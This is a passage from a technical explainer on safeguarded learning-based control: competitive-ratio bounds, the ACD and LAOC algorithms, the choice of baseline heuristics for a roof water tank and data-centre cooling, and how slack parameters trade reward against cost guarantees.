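With N = 100, this is 3.8 if E is 4 and 99 if E is 10,000. It never exceeds the smaller of the two errors, so a very inaccurate learned forecast does little more damage than the default would. If both forecasts err in the same direction, averaging can't help, and the true term can be up to twice as large. Over a long run with a suitable k, the ratio approaches 1 when the learned forecast is perfect and stays bounded however bad the forecast is.

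This conclusion holds only if the optimal cost grows in proportion to the length of the run. If the tank could have stayed at 40 all day, the optimal cost is zero and the ratio is infinite. In baseline guarantees, additive slack handles the same problem.

For linear systems with quadratic costs, Li also gives a lower bound that matches the guarantee up to constants. Li states the theorem for any policy, but the proof covers only controllers that mix the two forecasts.

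Li tested the method on a simulated robot following a curve for 200 steps. The forecasts were perfect except in the middle third of the run, when an attacker corrupted them in two of every five steps. Ordinary predictive control became unstable. The new controller's confidence dropped to almost zero, and it had the lowest total cost of the four controllers, including one that never used the forecasts. On a simulated nonlinear robot arm, it also had lower peaks in cost than the controllers it was compared with.

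This method would suit the roof tank because the controller can calculate each hour's demand once the hour is over. It wouldn't work with noisy measurements or with a learned policy that only proposes actions, and Li leaves both cases to future work.

### Are the ratios too loose to be useful?

A finite ratio can still be too large to help an operator choose a controller. With α = δ = 0.5, the leading terms of Rutten and colleagues' bound allow an algorithm with a consistency of 2 to incur about 1,000 times the optimal cost. This rules out unlimited losses, but an operator would be unlikely to accept it as a contractual guarantee.

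Li, Yang and Ren (2022), in *Expert-Calibrated Learning for Online Optimization with Switching Costs*, add that a bounded ratio doesn't imply a low average cost. A safeguard designed for the worst case also changes actions that were already good. This happened in the ERL experiments, where a learned policy did worse when combined with a safeguard it hadn't been trained with. Li, Yang and Ren train the policy and the safeguard together, on both forecast error and final cost. In simulations of a data centre that adjusts its electricity use, their method had a lower average cost and a lower worst observed ratio than the existing methods.

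Consistency can also be misleading, because it describes only perfect advice. Benomar and Perchet (2025), in *On Tradeoffs in Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, call an algorithm *brittle* if a tiny error in the advice can raise its ratio to the robustness bound. In their example, a searcher looks for a target on a line without knowing its direction or distance. With correct advice, a searcher following one optimal strategy walks at most 3 times the distance to the target. But if the target is just beyond the predicted point, the searcher turns back too soon, searches the other side, and can walk 9 times the distance. Randomly overshooting the prediction prevents this jump. With one setting, the expected ratio is 4 instead of 3 when the advice is perfect, and at most about 4.2 when the prediction is 1% too short.

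A small forecast error does less harm in ski rental. If the skier expects 10 days and gets 9, buying on day 5 costs 14 instead of 9, a ratio of 1.6. But the standard rule is still needlessly cautious for some forecasts. Li, Christianson and Li (2025) show this in *Prediction-Specific Design of Learning-Augmented Algorithms* by calculating consistency and robustness separately for each forecast. Under the standard rule, a skier who expects a season shorter than 10 days waits until day 20 to buy, and pays 29 instead of 10 if the season is long. Buying on day 10 would reduce that to 19 and cost nothing extra if the forecast were right. For a forecast of 11 days, renting for all 11 and buying only if the season continues gives a consistency of 1.1 and a robustness of 2.1, compared with 1.4 and 2.8 for buying on day 5.

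These improvements keep the overall worst-case bounds, so part of the looseness comes from the algorithms rather than the benchmark. However, Li, Christianson and Li expect that extending their method to problems with many rounds would require advice that doesn't depend on the algorithm's actions. A demand forecast for the tank meets this condition, but a learned pumping policy doesn't, because its proposals depend on how earlier pumping changed the tank's level.

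## Which heuristics can serve as the benchmark

ACD and LAOC keep a learner close to whatever baseline the operator supplies. A rule that never pumps would be a valid baseline for the roof tank, and a learner could then let the tank run dry without breaking the bound. The operator needs evidence from outside the algorithm that the baseline performs well.

### Three meanings of "verified"

In their 2023 paper, Yang and colleagues accept baselines with "verified cost performance in real systems" and heuristics with strong empirical results. In the water study, they also accept algorithms with a proven worst-case guarantee. "Verified" can therefore mean a proved competitive ratio, a long operating record or good test results, and the learner inherits a different kind of assurance from each.

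A baseline with a proven ratio to the optimum gives the learner the strongest guarantee. If that ratio is C, the chain rule gives the learner a ratio of at most (1 + λ)C, even on days unlike any before. But this bound holds only under the conditions of the baseline's proof. Regularized Online Balanced Descent (ROBD), one candidate in the water study, has a proven ratio only if it receives a perfect forecast of the next hour's demand. With a poor forecast, the learner still stays within a factor of 1 + λ of ROBD's cost, but neither has a proven ratio to the optimum.

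An operator can use a baseline's operating record to bound how often the learner's daily cost will be high. Suppose the baseline kept its daily cost at or below M on all of 3,650 recorded days. If days are independent and conditions stay the same, the operator can be 95% confident that the baseline exceeds M on fewer than one day in about 1,200. The anytime bound holds on each day separately, so whenever the baseline would have stayed within M, the learner stays within (1 + λ)M + Hb. The learner therefore exceeds this higher limit no more often than the baseline would exceed M. However, the record is no evidence of how the baseline would perform in conditions that never occurred during those ten years, such as a fire.

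The track record must also belong to the same rule that the safeguard uses. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes cooling control in most data centres as semi-automatic, with controllers that staff tune by hand. Suppose the roof tank's rule has a perfect record because a caretaker refills the tank by hand on the two worst days of each year. A simulated copy of the rule doesn't include the caretaker, so the virtual tank runs low on those two days. This raises the baseline's virtual cost, and with it the limit on the learner's cost, just when the operator most needs that limit to be tight.

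Test results also give a frequency, but it holds only for inputs like those in the test. If the test was a simulation, the simulator must also be accurate.

### What the algorithms require

ACD needs the baseline's action in the learner's actual state, and LAOC needs it in the virtual state. The baseline may never have reached either state, so a log of its past actions isn't enough. Human operators could choose these actions, but under LAOC they would have to decide every hour how to run a virtual tank. A model fitted to their past decisions would be easier to use, but it would be a new policy without their track record.

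Some rules also depend on past actions. The Anytown pump starts at one level and stops at a higher one. Between those levels, its action depends on whether it is already running, so the state must include the pump's status as well as the level.

ACD also requires the baseline to be smooth, meaning that its action changes by at most a finite amount L_π† per unit change in the state. On/off rules, including the Sequence of Operations, have no such limit, because a tiny change in the state can switch a machine from off to full power. ACD's proof therefore doesn't cover many of the rules that motivated it. LAOC avoids this problem because its fallback copies the virtual run's actions, and its proof assumes smoothness only of the system and the cost function.

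An operator could smooth an on/off rule to satisfy ACD, but the smoothed rule can magnify small differences in the tank's level. Suppose the roof tank's pumps deliver 8 cubic metres an hour when the tank holds less than 40 cubic metres and stop at 40. The operator replaces the jump with a steep ramp, from full power at 39 to zero at 40, so L_π† is 8. If two tanks on the ramp differ by 0.1 cubic metres, the emptier one receives 0.8 more and ends the hour 0.7 ahead, a gap seven times as large as the original. Spreading the ramp over 8 cubic metres would prevent this, but the resulting rule would behave quite differently from the one with the operating record.

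How quickly differences fade matters a great deal under ACD. Let H = 24, L_c = L_f = 1 and L_π† = 0.5. The weight on a deviation in the first round is then

Γ(1, 1) = 1 + 1.5 × [p(0) + p(1) + … + p(22)],

where p is the baseline's perturbation function. The last column below uses the first-round allowance of 0.3 from the earlier three-round example.

| Difference between two runs | Weight on a first-round deviation | Largest first deviation |
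|---|---|---|
| Halves each round | 4 | 0.075 |
| Persists | 35.5 | 0.0085 |
| Grows by 10% each round | 120 | 0.0025 |

A baseline that corrects itself quickly gives the learner 30 times as much initial freedom as one that slowly magnifies errors. The gap widens in longer episodes. Over a week of hourly decisions, the first weight would still be 4, while the others would be about 250 and 120 million.

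Industrial controllers may not have this property. Many use proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, which responds to the current error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. The review *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) notes that PID loops tend to become unstable when the equipment responds strongly to the control signal. The controller also stores the accumulated error, so the state has to include it.

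### Four candidates for the roof tank

The water study compared several controllers that could serve as baselines for the roof tank:

- Online gradient descent (OGD) repeatedly adjusts its action in the direction that reduces the risk, without any forecast.
- ROBD uses a forecast of the next hour's demand.
- LSTM-based model predictive control plans four hours ahead, using demand forecasts from a neural network called a long short-term memory (LSTM).
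- Tube model predictive control uses the same network but tries to keep the tank's level within a band, or tube, around a planned trajectory.

Yang and colleagues simulated 20 buildings for a year, using Californian electricity prices and carbon intensities from 2023. They based the water demand on hourly readings from university residence halls, scaled up tenfold to represent taller, busier buildings. The training data came from four halls and the test data from two others. In a second test, they added random noise to the demand, with a standard deviation of 30% of the maximum demand.

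The table shows each candidate's highest risk ratio in the two tests. The last column multiplies the noisy result by 1.4 to give the highest ratio a learner with λ = 0.4 could reach in that test with that candidate as its baseline.

| Candidate | Original demand | Noisy demand | Learner's limit with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROBD | 1.14 | 1.24 | 1.74 |
| OGD | 2.04 | 4.09 | 5.73 |
| Tube predictive control | 3.61 | 12.1 | 16.9 |
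| LSTM-based predictive control | 6.19 | 41.2 | 57.7 |

The paper defines the ratio as a controller's risk divided by the baseline's, but the results don't fit that definition. LAOC's default baseline was OGD, so OGD's ratio would be 1, not the reported 2.04, and LAOC's ratio of 2.76 with λ = 0.4 would exceed its bound of 1.4. The denominator appears to be the offline optimum's risk. If so, LAOC's ratio can be up to 2.86 with λ = 0.4 and 3.67 with λ = 0.8, and its reported ratios of 2.76 and 3.40 are within those bounds.

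With λ = 0.4, LAOC's average energy cost was 6.4% lower than OGD's, and its carbon emissions were 5.3% lower. With λ = 0.8, they were 8.9% and 8.2% lower. In the noisy test, LAOC's risk ratios rose to 4.36 and 5.68, again below the limits that OGD's ratio implies, and LAOC never broke its bound. Comparisons with the purely learned policy's energy cost are less reliable, because the published results list the same cost for that policy and for an equal mix of it with ROBD, although their emissions differ by more than 6%. One of the cost figures may be a copying error.

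LAOC would also have kept its bound with LSTM-based predictive control as the baseline, but the bound would have been almost worthless. In the original test, that controller's worst ratio was no better than the purely learned policy's 6.17. In the noisy test, the learned policy reached 11.0 with no safeguard, while a learner with λ = 0.4 and this baseline could have reached 57.7 without breaking the bound. If a baseline performs badly outside the range in which engineers tested it, the bound allows the learner to perform badly too.

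That range can be narrow. With artificial forecast errors averaging 3% of the largest possible demand, model predictive control had a worst ratio of 2.52. With the LSTM's forecasts, whose errors averaged 5%, the ratio rose to 6.19. The higher average may not explain the whole increase, because the two kinds of error may also have been distributed differently. Still, an operator who had tested the controller only with the better forecasts would have badly overestimated how good a benchmark it was.

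A simple rule can outperform a planner whose model is poor. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites a 2014 study by Maasoumy and colleagues in which rule-based control did better than model predictive control once the model's uncertainty exceeded about 67%. This is a reason to choose a baseline that needs few forecasts, even if a planner does better on ordinary days.

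ROBD had the lowest risk in both tests, but it had information about the next hour's demand that OGD didn't use, and a real building might not have an equally good forecast. A safer baseline also lowers the best performance the learner can reach. When Yang and colleagues ran LAOC with ROBD as the baseline, its energy costs and emissions were higher than with OGD or model predictive control.

The choice of baseline can matter more than the method of enforcement. A fixed mix of 20% learned policy and 80% ROBD had worst ratios of 2.44 and 3.32 in the two tests, both lower than LAOC's with OGD as the baseline and λ = 0.4. The mix has no guarantee and saved less energy and carbon, but ROBD is a much safer baseline than OGD.

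The test is weaker evidence about rare events than you would expect from 7,300 building-days (twenty buildings over a year), because Yang and colleagues generated the demand from two halls' records of about 130 days each. Even ROBD's 1.24 is only the worst ratio found in variations on those records.

### Evidence from cooling plants

Live trials of learned cooling controllers show how existing rules perform as benchmarks and as fallbacks. In Luo and colleagues' trials in commercial buildings, the controller had to respect 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on sensor readings such as water temperatures. It could satisfy the action constraints with certainty, but it relied on a prediction model to satisfy the sensor constraints.

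The Sequence of Operations also broke some of the sensor constraints. The engineers had set several constraints too tightly, and facility managers had never needed to write their requirements so precisely. A bound relative to the baseline would tolerate some of these mistakes, because an overly strict temperature limit raises both policies' costs on the same hot afternoon. But the operator would have to combine 24 readings into a single cost, and the bound would allow a good result on one reading to offset a bad result on another.

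The rule-based Sequence of Operations ran the plant by default, and the learner could take over only after an operator flipped a switch. Control returned to the rules automatically if the learner had no action left or broke a constraint by more than a tolerable amount. Either the researchers or the building-management company could also end the learner's control at any time.

This arrangement has no equivalent of LAOC's reservation. An automatic handover may happen only after a constraint has been broken, and the rules then start from whatever condition the learner left the plant in. To protect the equipment, the learner could not switch a chiller on and off more than once every two hours. If the same limit applies to the rules and they take over just after the learner has shut down a chiller, they might be unable to restart it in time.

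Luo and colleagues also had trouble learning from a deterministic baseline's log. The existing rules had kept many settings constant, so models trained on the log often ignored the actions when predicting energy use. Training only on the learner's own data worked better, although there was about a tenth as much of it. The long record that makes a baseline trustworthy may therefore do little to help estimate the constants that ACD needs.

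Zhan and colleagues tested their learned policy in a working data centre in China that hosted a large video-sharing website. The policy controlled air-cooling units for more than 2,000 hours during 2024. Compared with the existing PID controllers, it cut the ratio of the units' energy use to the servers' by 14% to 21%, with no observed violations of the safety limits.

The data centre's operator introduced the policy in stages. The policy controlled four of the 10 or 11 units in each room at first, then six, and finally all of them. In the early stages, the remaining units stayed under PID control and could have compensated for some of the learner's mistakes. The baseline was therefore a backup as well as a benchmark until the learner controlled every unit.

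The PID controllers were not an ideal benchmark. In one two-day period, several fans ran at an almost constant speed for a long time, and then speeds and valve openings briefly changed drastically. This behaviour would be awkward for ACD, which needs smooth reactions. In another test, the PID controller left its fan speed unchanged while the load on one rack of servers dropped and rose sharply. That is smooth, but it wastes energy and could be dangerous if the load rose further.

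The results are good evidence of energy savings but weaker evidence of safety. In the longest comparison, the learned policy ran for 14 days and the PID controllers for the next 14, so they ran under different weather and server loads. Both kept the cold aisles below the 25°C limit. Even if every hour were an independent trial, 2,000 hours without a violation would be compatible with about 13 hours of violations a year. The policy learned to avoid high temperatures through penalties in its reward, and *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* notes that such penalties give no hard guarantee for individual decisions.

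*Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tests each proposed action in a *digital twin*, a simulation continually updated with sensor data, before using it. The system replaces unsafe actions with the nearest safe ones, and an expert can reject the result and return to a conservative strategy. In case studies on a real data centre's cooling system, it used up to 4.09% less energy than conventional control while still meeting the service requirements. A twin could also supply the virtual state that LAOC needs, but LAOC's proof assumes an exact model, and a twin fitted to data will always have some error.

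The savings in these trials aren't directly comparable because the baselines differed. Luo and colleagues' learner was compared with rules that engineers had tuned for the trial, while Zhan and colleagues' was compared with PID controllers that the staff ran conservatively to prevent overheating. A wasteful baseline increases a learner's measured savings, but it isn't necessarily a bad benchmark for safety. If the guarantee covers only temperature, a rule that overcools the building in mild weather sets a strict limit while leaving plenty of energy to save.

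None of the three groups enforced a bound relative to the baseline's cost, so their trials are not field tests of ACD or LAOC. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* treats Luo and colleagues' trials as two field experiments rather than a lasting deployment. It also does not count Google's data-centre cooling system as reinforcement learning without a public primary source showing that it is. Operators have become more cautious. In industry surveys that Zhang and colleagues cite, the share of respondents who trusted AI to make operating decisions fell from 76% in 2022 to 58% in 2024, partly because respondents worried that AI would introduce new points of failure.

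## How much reward the slack terms buy

For a given baseline, the slack terms λ and b determine how much of the learned policy's advantage remains under the safeguard. Yang and colleagues bound the loss in reward for both of their algorithms, ACD and LAOC. Both bounds shrink as the slack grows, but neither is a reliable estimate of how much a particular system would lose.

### The bound for ACD

The theorem in Yang and colleagues' 2023 paper compares the best policy that acts through ACD with the best unconstrained policy, which ignores the cost limit. The expected reward lost in each episode is at most

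E[ Σₕ L_Q,h · max{0, η − (λε + b + ΔGₕ)/Γ(h, h)} ].

- η is the largest distance, over all states, between the best unconstrained policy's action and the baseline's.
- λε + b is the new slack that ACD can count on in every round.
- ΔGₕ is the extra slack that ACD finds by looking at past costs. It equals Rₕ₋₁ when that is positive and zero otherwise.
- Γ(h, h) is the price of one unit of deviation, so the fraction is a deviation that ACD is sure to permit in round h.
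- L_Q,h is the most reward, from round h to the end of the episode, that changing the action by one unit can cost.

In each round, the bound multiplies the part of the gap η that ACD may not cover by the maximum reward per unit. The expectation is needed because ΔGₕ depends on random costs.

In the earlier three-round example, the prices were 3.25, 2.5 and 1. Suppose η = 1, L_Q,h = 2 in every round, and past costs add no slack.

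| λε + b | Gap left in round 1 | Gap left in round 2 | Gap left in round 3 | Bound on lost reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 0.3 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 4.98 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0 | 2.58 |
| 2.5 | 0.23 | 0 | 0 | 0.46 |
| 3.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first unit of slack reduces the bound by 3.42, and the last 0.75 units reduce it by only 0.46. Slack reduces the bound most in round 3, where a deviation has no later consequences. Once it covers the whole gap in that round, more slack helps only in the earlier rounds, where deviations use more of it. With ε = 1 and b = 0, reducing the bound to zero would take λ = 3.25, which would allow the learner's cost to be 4.25 times the baseline's.

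The same slack per round removes a smaller share of the maximum loss in a longer episode. A slack of 0.3 per round removes 17% in the three-round example. Over 24 rounds, it removes about 9% if differences between two runs of the baseline halve each round, and about 4% if they persist. Slack also removes less if the operator overestimates the constants. Entering L_f = 2 when the true value is 1 raises the bound at 0.3 from 4.98 to 5.14, and raises the slack needed to eliminate it from 3.25 to 5.5 units.

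### Why λ may buy nothing in advance

The multiplicative slack λ enters the guaranteed part of the bound only as λε. If a round can have zero cost, ε is zero, so only b contributes to the guaranteed part, however large λ is.

λ can still help once costs arrive. Suppose ε and b are both zero, λ is 0.2, and the learner observes a cost of 4 in each of the first two rounds. It has to copy the baseline in round 1, but then gains slack from the observed costs, and the bound falls from 6 to 3.89. If the baseline is perfect and has no cost in any round, there is nothing for λ to multiply, and the bound stays at 6. A better baseline can therefore leave the learner less room to earn reward.

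On the invented day at the roof tank, λ = 0.25 and b = 9 gave the same cost ceiling. Under ACD, b = 9 would let the learner change the amount pumped by about 5 litres in hour 1, while λ = 0.25 would allow no change until hour 2. If the learner copied the baseline until hour 20, it could then change the amount pumped by 560 litres with b = 9 and by 530 litres with λ = 0.25.

The slack term b allows extra cost even on days when the baseline would have had none. An operator who wants the learner to match the baseline on its best days should keep b small, though the learner may then earn little extra reward on those days.

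### Where the bound is loose

The proof bounds the loss of the best ACD policy by using a simpler policy, which gives ACD the best unconstrained action to project in every round. The best ACD policy earns at least as much reward as this one, so its loss can't be larger. Some inequalities in the printed proof are the wrong way round, as if the learner were minimising reward, but reversing them repairs it.

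The simpler policy uses its allowance as soon as it can, while a better one might save it for a round where deviating uses less of it. The proof also applies the largest gap η to every state, although the two policies may nearly agree in many states.

The theorem's bound is also loose because it uses the steepest slope, L_Q,h. Reward usually changes little near the best action, unless that action is at a physical limit such as a pump's maximum output. Suppose the reward lost in a round is the square of the remaining gap. The slope is then 2 at a gap of 1, so the theorem gives the same figures as before. The simpler policy would actually lose 3 at zero slack instead of 6, and about 2.1 at a slack of 0.3 instead of 4.98. At a slack of 2.5 it would lose about 0.05, so closing the last of the gap would hardly be worth the extra risk.

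### The bound for LAOC

In the water study, the learner minimises a loss that combines the energy bill, carbon emissions and the tank's deviation from its target level. A higher loss therefore means a lower reward. Yang and colleagues prove that LAOC's expected loss exceeds the unguarded learned policy's by at most

B · E[ Σₕ max{0, δₕ − (√(1+λ) − 1)² · G · rₕ†} ].

Here δₕ is the distance between the learned policy's action and the baseline's when each runs separately, and rₕ† is the baseline's cost in round h. The constants G and B depend on the system. G is smaller when deviations affect later states more strongly, and B converts the remaining gap into lost reward.

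The factor containing λ is very small when the slack is small.

| λ | Highest permitted cost relative to the baseline | (√(1+λ) − 1)² | √(1+λ) − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.002 | 0.049 |
| 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.034 | 0.183 |
| 0.8 | 1.8 | 0.117 | 0.342 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.536 | 0.732 |

Doubling λ from 0.4 to 0.8 multiplies the factor by about 3.5. According to this bound, an operator who allows 10% extra cost gains almost nothing, and most of the benefit requires more slack than many operators would accept.

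Part of this pessimism comes from a shortcut in the proof. An earlier step shows that LAOC permits an action if its *squared* distance from the baseline's action is below a limit proportional to (√(1+λ) − 1)². The permitted distance therefore grows in proportion to √(1+λ) − 1, the last column of the table. The proof then uses the size of the action set to replace this condition with a stricter one on the unsquared distance.

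For the roof tank, suppose one later hour remains to be protected, the baseline's cost is 36, and the pumps deliver between 0 and 8 cubic metres an hour. With λ = 0.4, the squared condition allows a deviation of 0.78 cubic metres, and the stricter condition allows only 0.08.

The bound also leaves out any slack the learner has saved, because it uses only the baseline's cost in the current round. And B can be very large. On the tank, changing the level or the amount pumped by one unit changes the next level by one unit. If the learned policy changes its pumping by half a cubic metre for each cubic metre of level, B contains powers of 2 that reach tens of millions over 24 hours.

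The bound therefore shows which quantities matter, but it doesn't predict how much reward an operator can expect. In the water tests, λ = 0.4 preserved about half of the emissions savings that the unguarded policy achieved over the baseline, and λ = 0.8 preserved nearly four-fifths, far more than the small factors in the bound suggest.

### The loss that training removes

Both theorems leave out the reward lost while the policy is still learning. Yang and colleagues prove a second bound that compares the version of LAOC trained with the safeguard in place to the best unconstrained policy. This bound has the same penalty for the safeguard, which more data does not reduce, plus a new term that shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of training sequences. Four times as much data therefore roughly halves the new term.

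The 2023 paper has a similar result for ACRL. With probability at least 1 − δ, the total reward lost over K episodes, compared with the best ACD policy, is at most

1 + dHV + 4√(dβKH) + H√(2KH·log(1/δ)).

V is the largest possible total reward in an episode. The *Eluder dimension*, d, measures how many different observations the learner may need before its past data determine its predictions for new situations. β sets the width of the confidence set of models.

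If the distribution of transitions can be written as a weighted sum of known features, with unknown weights, the learning loss grows roughly with √K. Adding the loss from the safeguard gives

total loss ≤ K × (the ACD bound per episode) + a term of order √(H³V²K·log(1/δ)), up to logarithmic factors.

For example, take the safeguard's bound of 4.98 per episode and suppose the learning term is 50√K after K episodes. After 100 episodes, each part is at most about 500. After 10,000 episodes, the learning part is at most 5,000, or 0.5 per episode, while the safeguard's part is at most 49,800.

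More slack reduces the permanent loss, but it can also slow learning, because a larger λ or b permits more actions for the learner to explore. Yang and colleagues point out this effect for both algorithms. An operator who runs a system for only a few dozen episodes may therefore gain little from extra slack, because the learner won't have time to learn to use it well.

### Why conservative bandits pay only once

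In conservative bandits, caution adds a fixed loss over the whole run, apart from logarithmic factors. ACRL's bound instead adds a loss in every episode, even after training has finished.

Certainty doesn't explain the difference, because Du and colleagues' bound also holds with certainty and still adds only a one-off amount to the regret. Keeping the added regret fixed doesn't require carrying gains from one episode to the next either, since StepMix adds only a fixed term without allowing this.

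The main reason is that in all these bandit and episodic problems, cost and reward are the same quantity. Once the learner has identified a better option, playing it raises the reward and moves the learner further above the floor, so the constraint matters only while the learner is uncertain. In the data-centre problem, postponing jobs raises both the reward and the cost of delay. Even a perfectly trained policy would earn more reward by postponing more than the bound allows, and good carbon results on Monday don't permit longer delays on Tuesday.

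ACD would lose reward permanently even if cost and reward were the same, because its safe sets don't grow with experience. It would still limit how far the learner could move towards an action that the data had shown to lower the cost.

In a bandit with four alternatives and a default reward of 0.5, reducing α from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the added regret term K/(αμ₀) from 80 to 800, before logarithmic factors. Wu and colleagues point out that this term is no longer constant if α shrinks as the run length n grows. With α = 1/√n, for example, the worst-case added regret grows with √n. When α is as small as 1/n, the total reward that can be given up for exploration stays constant however long the run is.

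A small α does less harm if the default is nearly the best arm and most of the alternatives are clearly worse. The learner can then rule out the bad arms after a few trials, and it loses little reward in the extra rounds it plays the default. The closest equivalent in ACD's bound is a small η, which means the baseline already acts much like the best policy.

### Is the loss inevitable?

Yang and colleagues' theorem for ACD gives an upper bound on the lost reward, so it doesn't prove that any reward must be lost. They call the bound "intrinsic and inevitable" because further training can't bring it to zero, and they argue that only a subset of all policies satisfies the constraint. But the best policy overall may belong to that subset, in which case the constraint doesn't reduce the reward that can be achieved.

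In some systems, the loss is unavoidable. In one version of the three-round example, the baseline incurs a cost of 1 in every round, and each deviation adds as much cost as the constants allow. The learner earns 2 units of reward per unit of deviation, up to a deviation of 1 per round. An unconstrained policy deviates fully in every round and earns 6 more than the baseline.

With λ = 0.2 and b = 0.1, the learner may exceed the baseline's total cost by 0.9. The best plan is to copy the baseline for two rounds and then deviate by 0.9 in round 3, where deviating adds the least cost. This earns 1.8, so the loss is 4.2. No policy that respects the bound can do better, even with perfect knowledge of the system. ACD permits this plan because unused allowance carries over. The theorem's figure of 4.98 is higher only because the policy in the proof doesn't save its unused allowance. With no slack,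 every permitted policy loses the full 6, which matches the theorem exactly.

In other systems, ACD causes the whole loss. With no slack, the rule that fills the tank towards 41 instead of 40 met the definition, but ACD rejected it. If that rule also earned the highest reward, the guarantee itself would not reduce the reward, and ACD would lose all of the improvement.

The theorem bounds the combined loss from the guarantee and from ACD's stricter condition, but doesn't show how much comes from each. The learning result doesn't show this either, because it compares ACRL only with the best ACD policy. A less cautious safeguard could recover some of the lost reward without weakening the guarantee.

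A theorem shows that a loss is inevitable only if it applies to every permitted policy. Wu and colleagues' lower bound for conservative bandits shows that any algorithm that respects the floor must do badly on some set of arms. Li states a similar result for controllers that use forecasts, but the proof covers only controllers that mix two forecasts. Li's upper and lower bounds match only if the optimal cost grows fast enough to outweigh the cost of learning how far to trust the forecasts. Yang and colleagues give no lower bound of this kind.

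### When a little more slack makes a large difference

ACD's bound falls steadily as slack increases, because the learner can use a small allowance to make a small change. This isn't possible when actions are all or nothing. If switching on a pump would add 0.31 to the cost, the learner gets none of the reward until the slack reaches 0.31, and then gets all of it. With the fixed budgets that McMahan and Zhu study, a tiny change in either the costs or the budget can cause the same kind of jump.

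A little slack can also make the computation easier. For fixed budgets, McMahan and Zhu give an efficient method that tracks the cost so far on a coarse grid and rounds it down, so that it never rejects a policy that the true budget allows. The resulting policy earns at least as much reward as the best one within the budget, but it may exceed the budget by a chosen amount, such as 1%. This works if the largest possible cost in a round isn't too large relative to the budget or the size of the problem.

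An operator with a firm limit can run the method with a slightly smaller budget, so that the overrun stays within the limit. This weakens the reward guarantee, because the best policy for the smaller budget may earn much less.

### A test on carbon-aware computing

Yang and colleagues measured how slack affected reward in a simulated data centre. In each round, the controller decides how much energy to use on jobs that can wait, such as training models or processing batches of data. A random share of the backlog, up to 10%, drops out, new jobs arrive, and the servers complete a random amount of work that averages 0.8 units per kilowatt-hour.

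If x is the remaining backlog, the cost of the round is x² + x + 1. The reward increases with the square root of the work completed. It falls with the square of any energy use beyond the renewable supply, and with the square of the change in energy use from the previous round. The baseline policy does not take the reward into account and uses estimates of demand and server performance to keep the backlog low.

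The researchers turned three months of 2019 data into 4,000 training episodes and tested the policies on the last two months of the year. They tried values of λ from 0 to 10, with b equal to 2 or 6. They measured regret against an unconstrained learner after all 4,000 episodes, so the true loss could be larger if that learner was not yet optimal.

More slack eventually led to lower regret, as the theorem suggests. The learner with λ = 2 and b = 2 converged faster than those with more slack, but they overtook it after about 200 episodes. At every setting, a policy trained with ACD had lower regret than one that was trained without it and had ACD added afterwards. An untrained network with ACD had a regret of 61 to 64.5, far above the trained policies, so slack is of little use without training.

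The unconstrained learner's high costs weren't confined to its worst episode. Its average cost was 2,070, compared with 27.92 for the baseline.

ACD's record of no violations is less impressive than it sounds, because λ = 2 already permits three times the baseline's cost. Each round costs at least 1, so an episode has at most 27 rounds and probably represents a 24-hour day. If so, the backlog accounted for only about 11 of the baseline's worst cost of 34.95. With λ = 2 and b = 2, a learner's backlog could have added 129 without breaking the bound. Users might notice a delay cost almost 12 times as high.

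Yang and colleagues also don't list the Lipschitz constants they gave ACD, so their results don't show how much reward an operator would lose by choosing more cautious ones.

### Why looser slack led to more violations

The learner with a limit only on its average cost broke the anytime bound about twice as often with λ = 6 as with λ = 2. Yang and colleagues don't explain the increase, but the larger λ raised both the learner's limit on average cost and the ceiling for each episode.

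An invented example shows how violations can then become more common. Suppose the baseline costs 10 every day and b is zero.

| λ | Daily ceiling and average limit | Learner's daily costs | Average | Days above the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 20 on seven days, 50 on three | 29 | 3 of 10 |
| 6 | 70 | 40 on four days, 85 on six | 67 | 6 of 10 |

The learner respects its average limit in both cases. With the higher limit, it finds a more rewarding policy that exceeds the ceiling on most days and makes up for it on the others. Violations would become rarer if λ were so large that the learner no longer used all of its allowance.

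Timing may also contribute, because the anytime bound applies after every round, while the average limit applies to the cost of a whole episode. A learner with more freedom to postpone work may build up a large backlog in the morning and break the bound then, even if it finishes the day below the ceiling.

*Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) describes a related problem when a learner chooses a policy in each round. Common methods control the sum of the differences between expected cost and a limit, so rounds below the limit cancel out rounds above it. The paper uses a measure of violation that prevents this. But the expected cost in each round is an average over situations, such as hot and mild days, so a policy can still exceed the limit in some of them. The paper therefore also studies a constraint that applies in every situation separately.

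McMahan and Zhu prove that, for fixed budgets, lowering the average limit until the violations stop can lose an arbitrarily large amount of reward. The lower limit restricts the learner every day, including days when a higher cost would have been safe.

### A test on running AI models

Yang and colleagues' other simulation is of a small data centre that answers requests with AI models of different sizes. Larger models give better answers but use more energy. A battery stores renewable energy but loses unpredictable amounts in charging and discharging, and the centre uses fossil energy when the battery runs out. The cost in each round is the square of the fossil energy used. The reward depends mainly on how much demand the centre serves and how well the models perform. The baseline meets demand when it predicts that the battery will be sufficient, and otherwise limits the estimated emissions.

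Demand came from records of the power used by a large language model. With λ = 5 and b = 6, an unconstrained learner had the lowest regret, followed by a learner with only an average limit, and then ACRL. The baseline's regret was 51.4, well above all three. Raising λ to 7 reduced ACRL's regret.

In this simulation, the cost is zero whenever the battery is sufficient, so ε is zero and the guaranteed slack was 6 per round for both values of λ. The larger λ could help only after the learner had observed some fossil energy use, which suggests that the slack ACD gains from observed costs can be useful in practice. Yang and colleagues don't report violation rates, so the simulation doesn't show how often the learner with the average limit would have broken the stricter bound in return for its higher reward.
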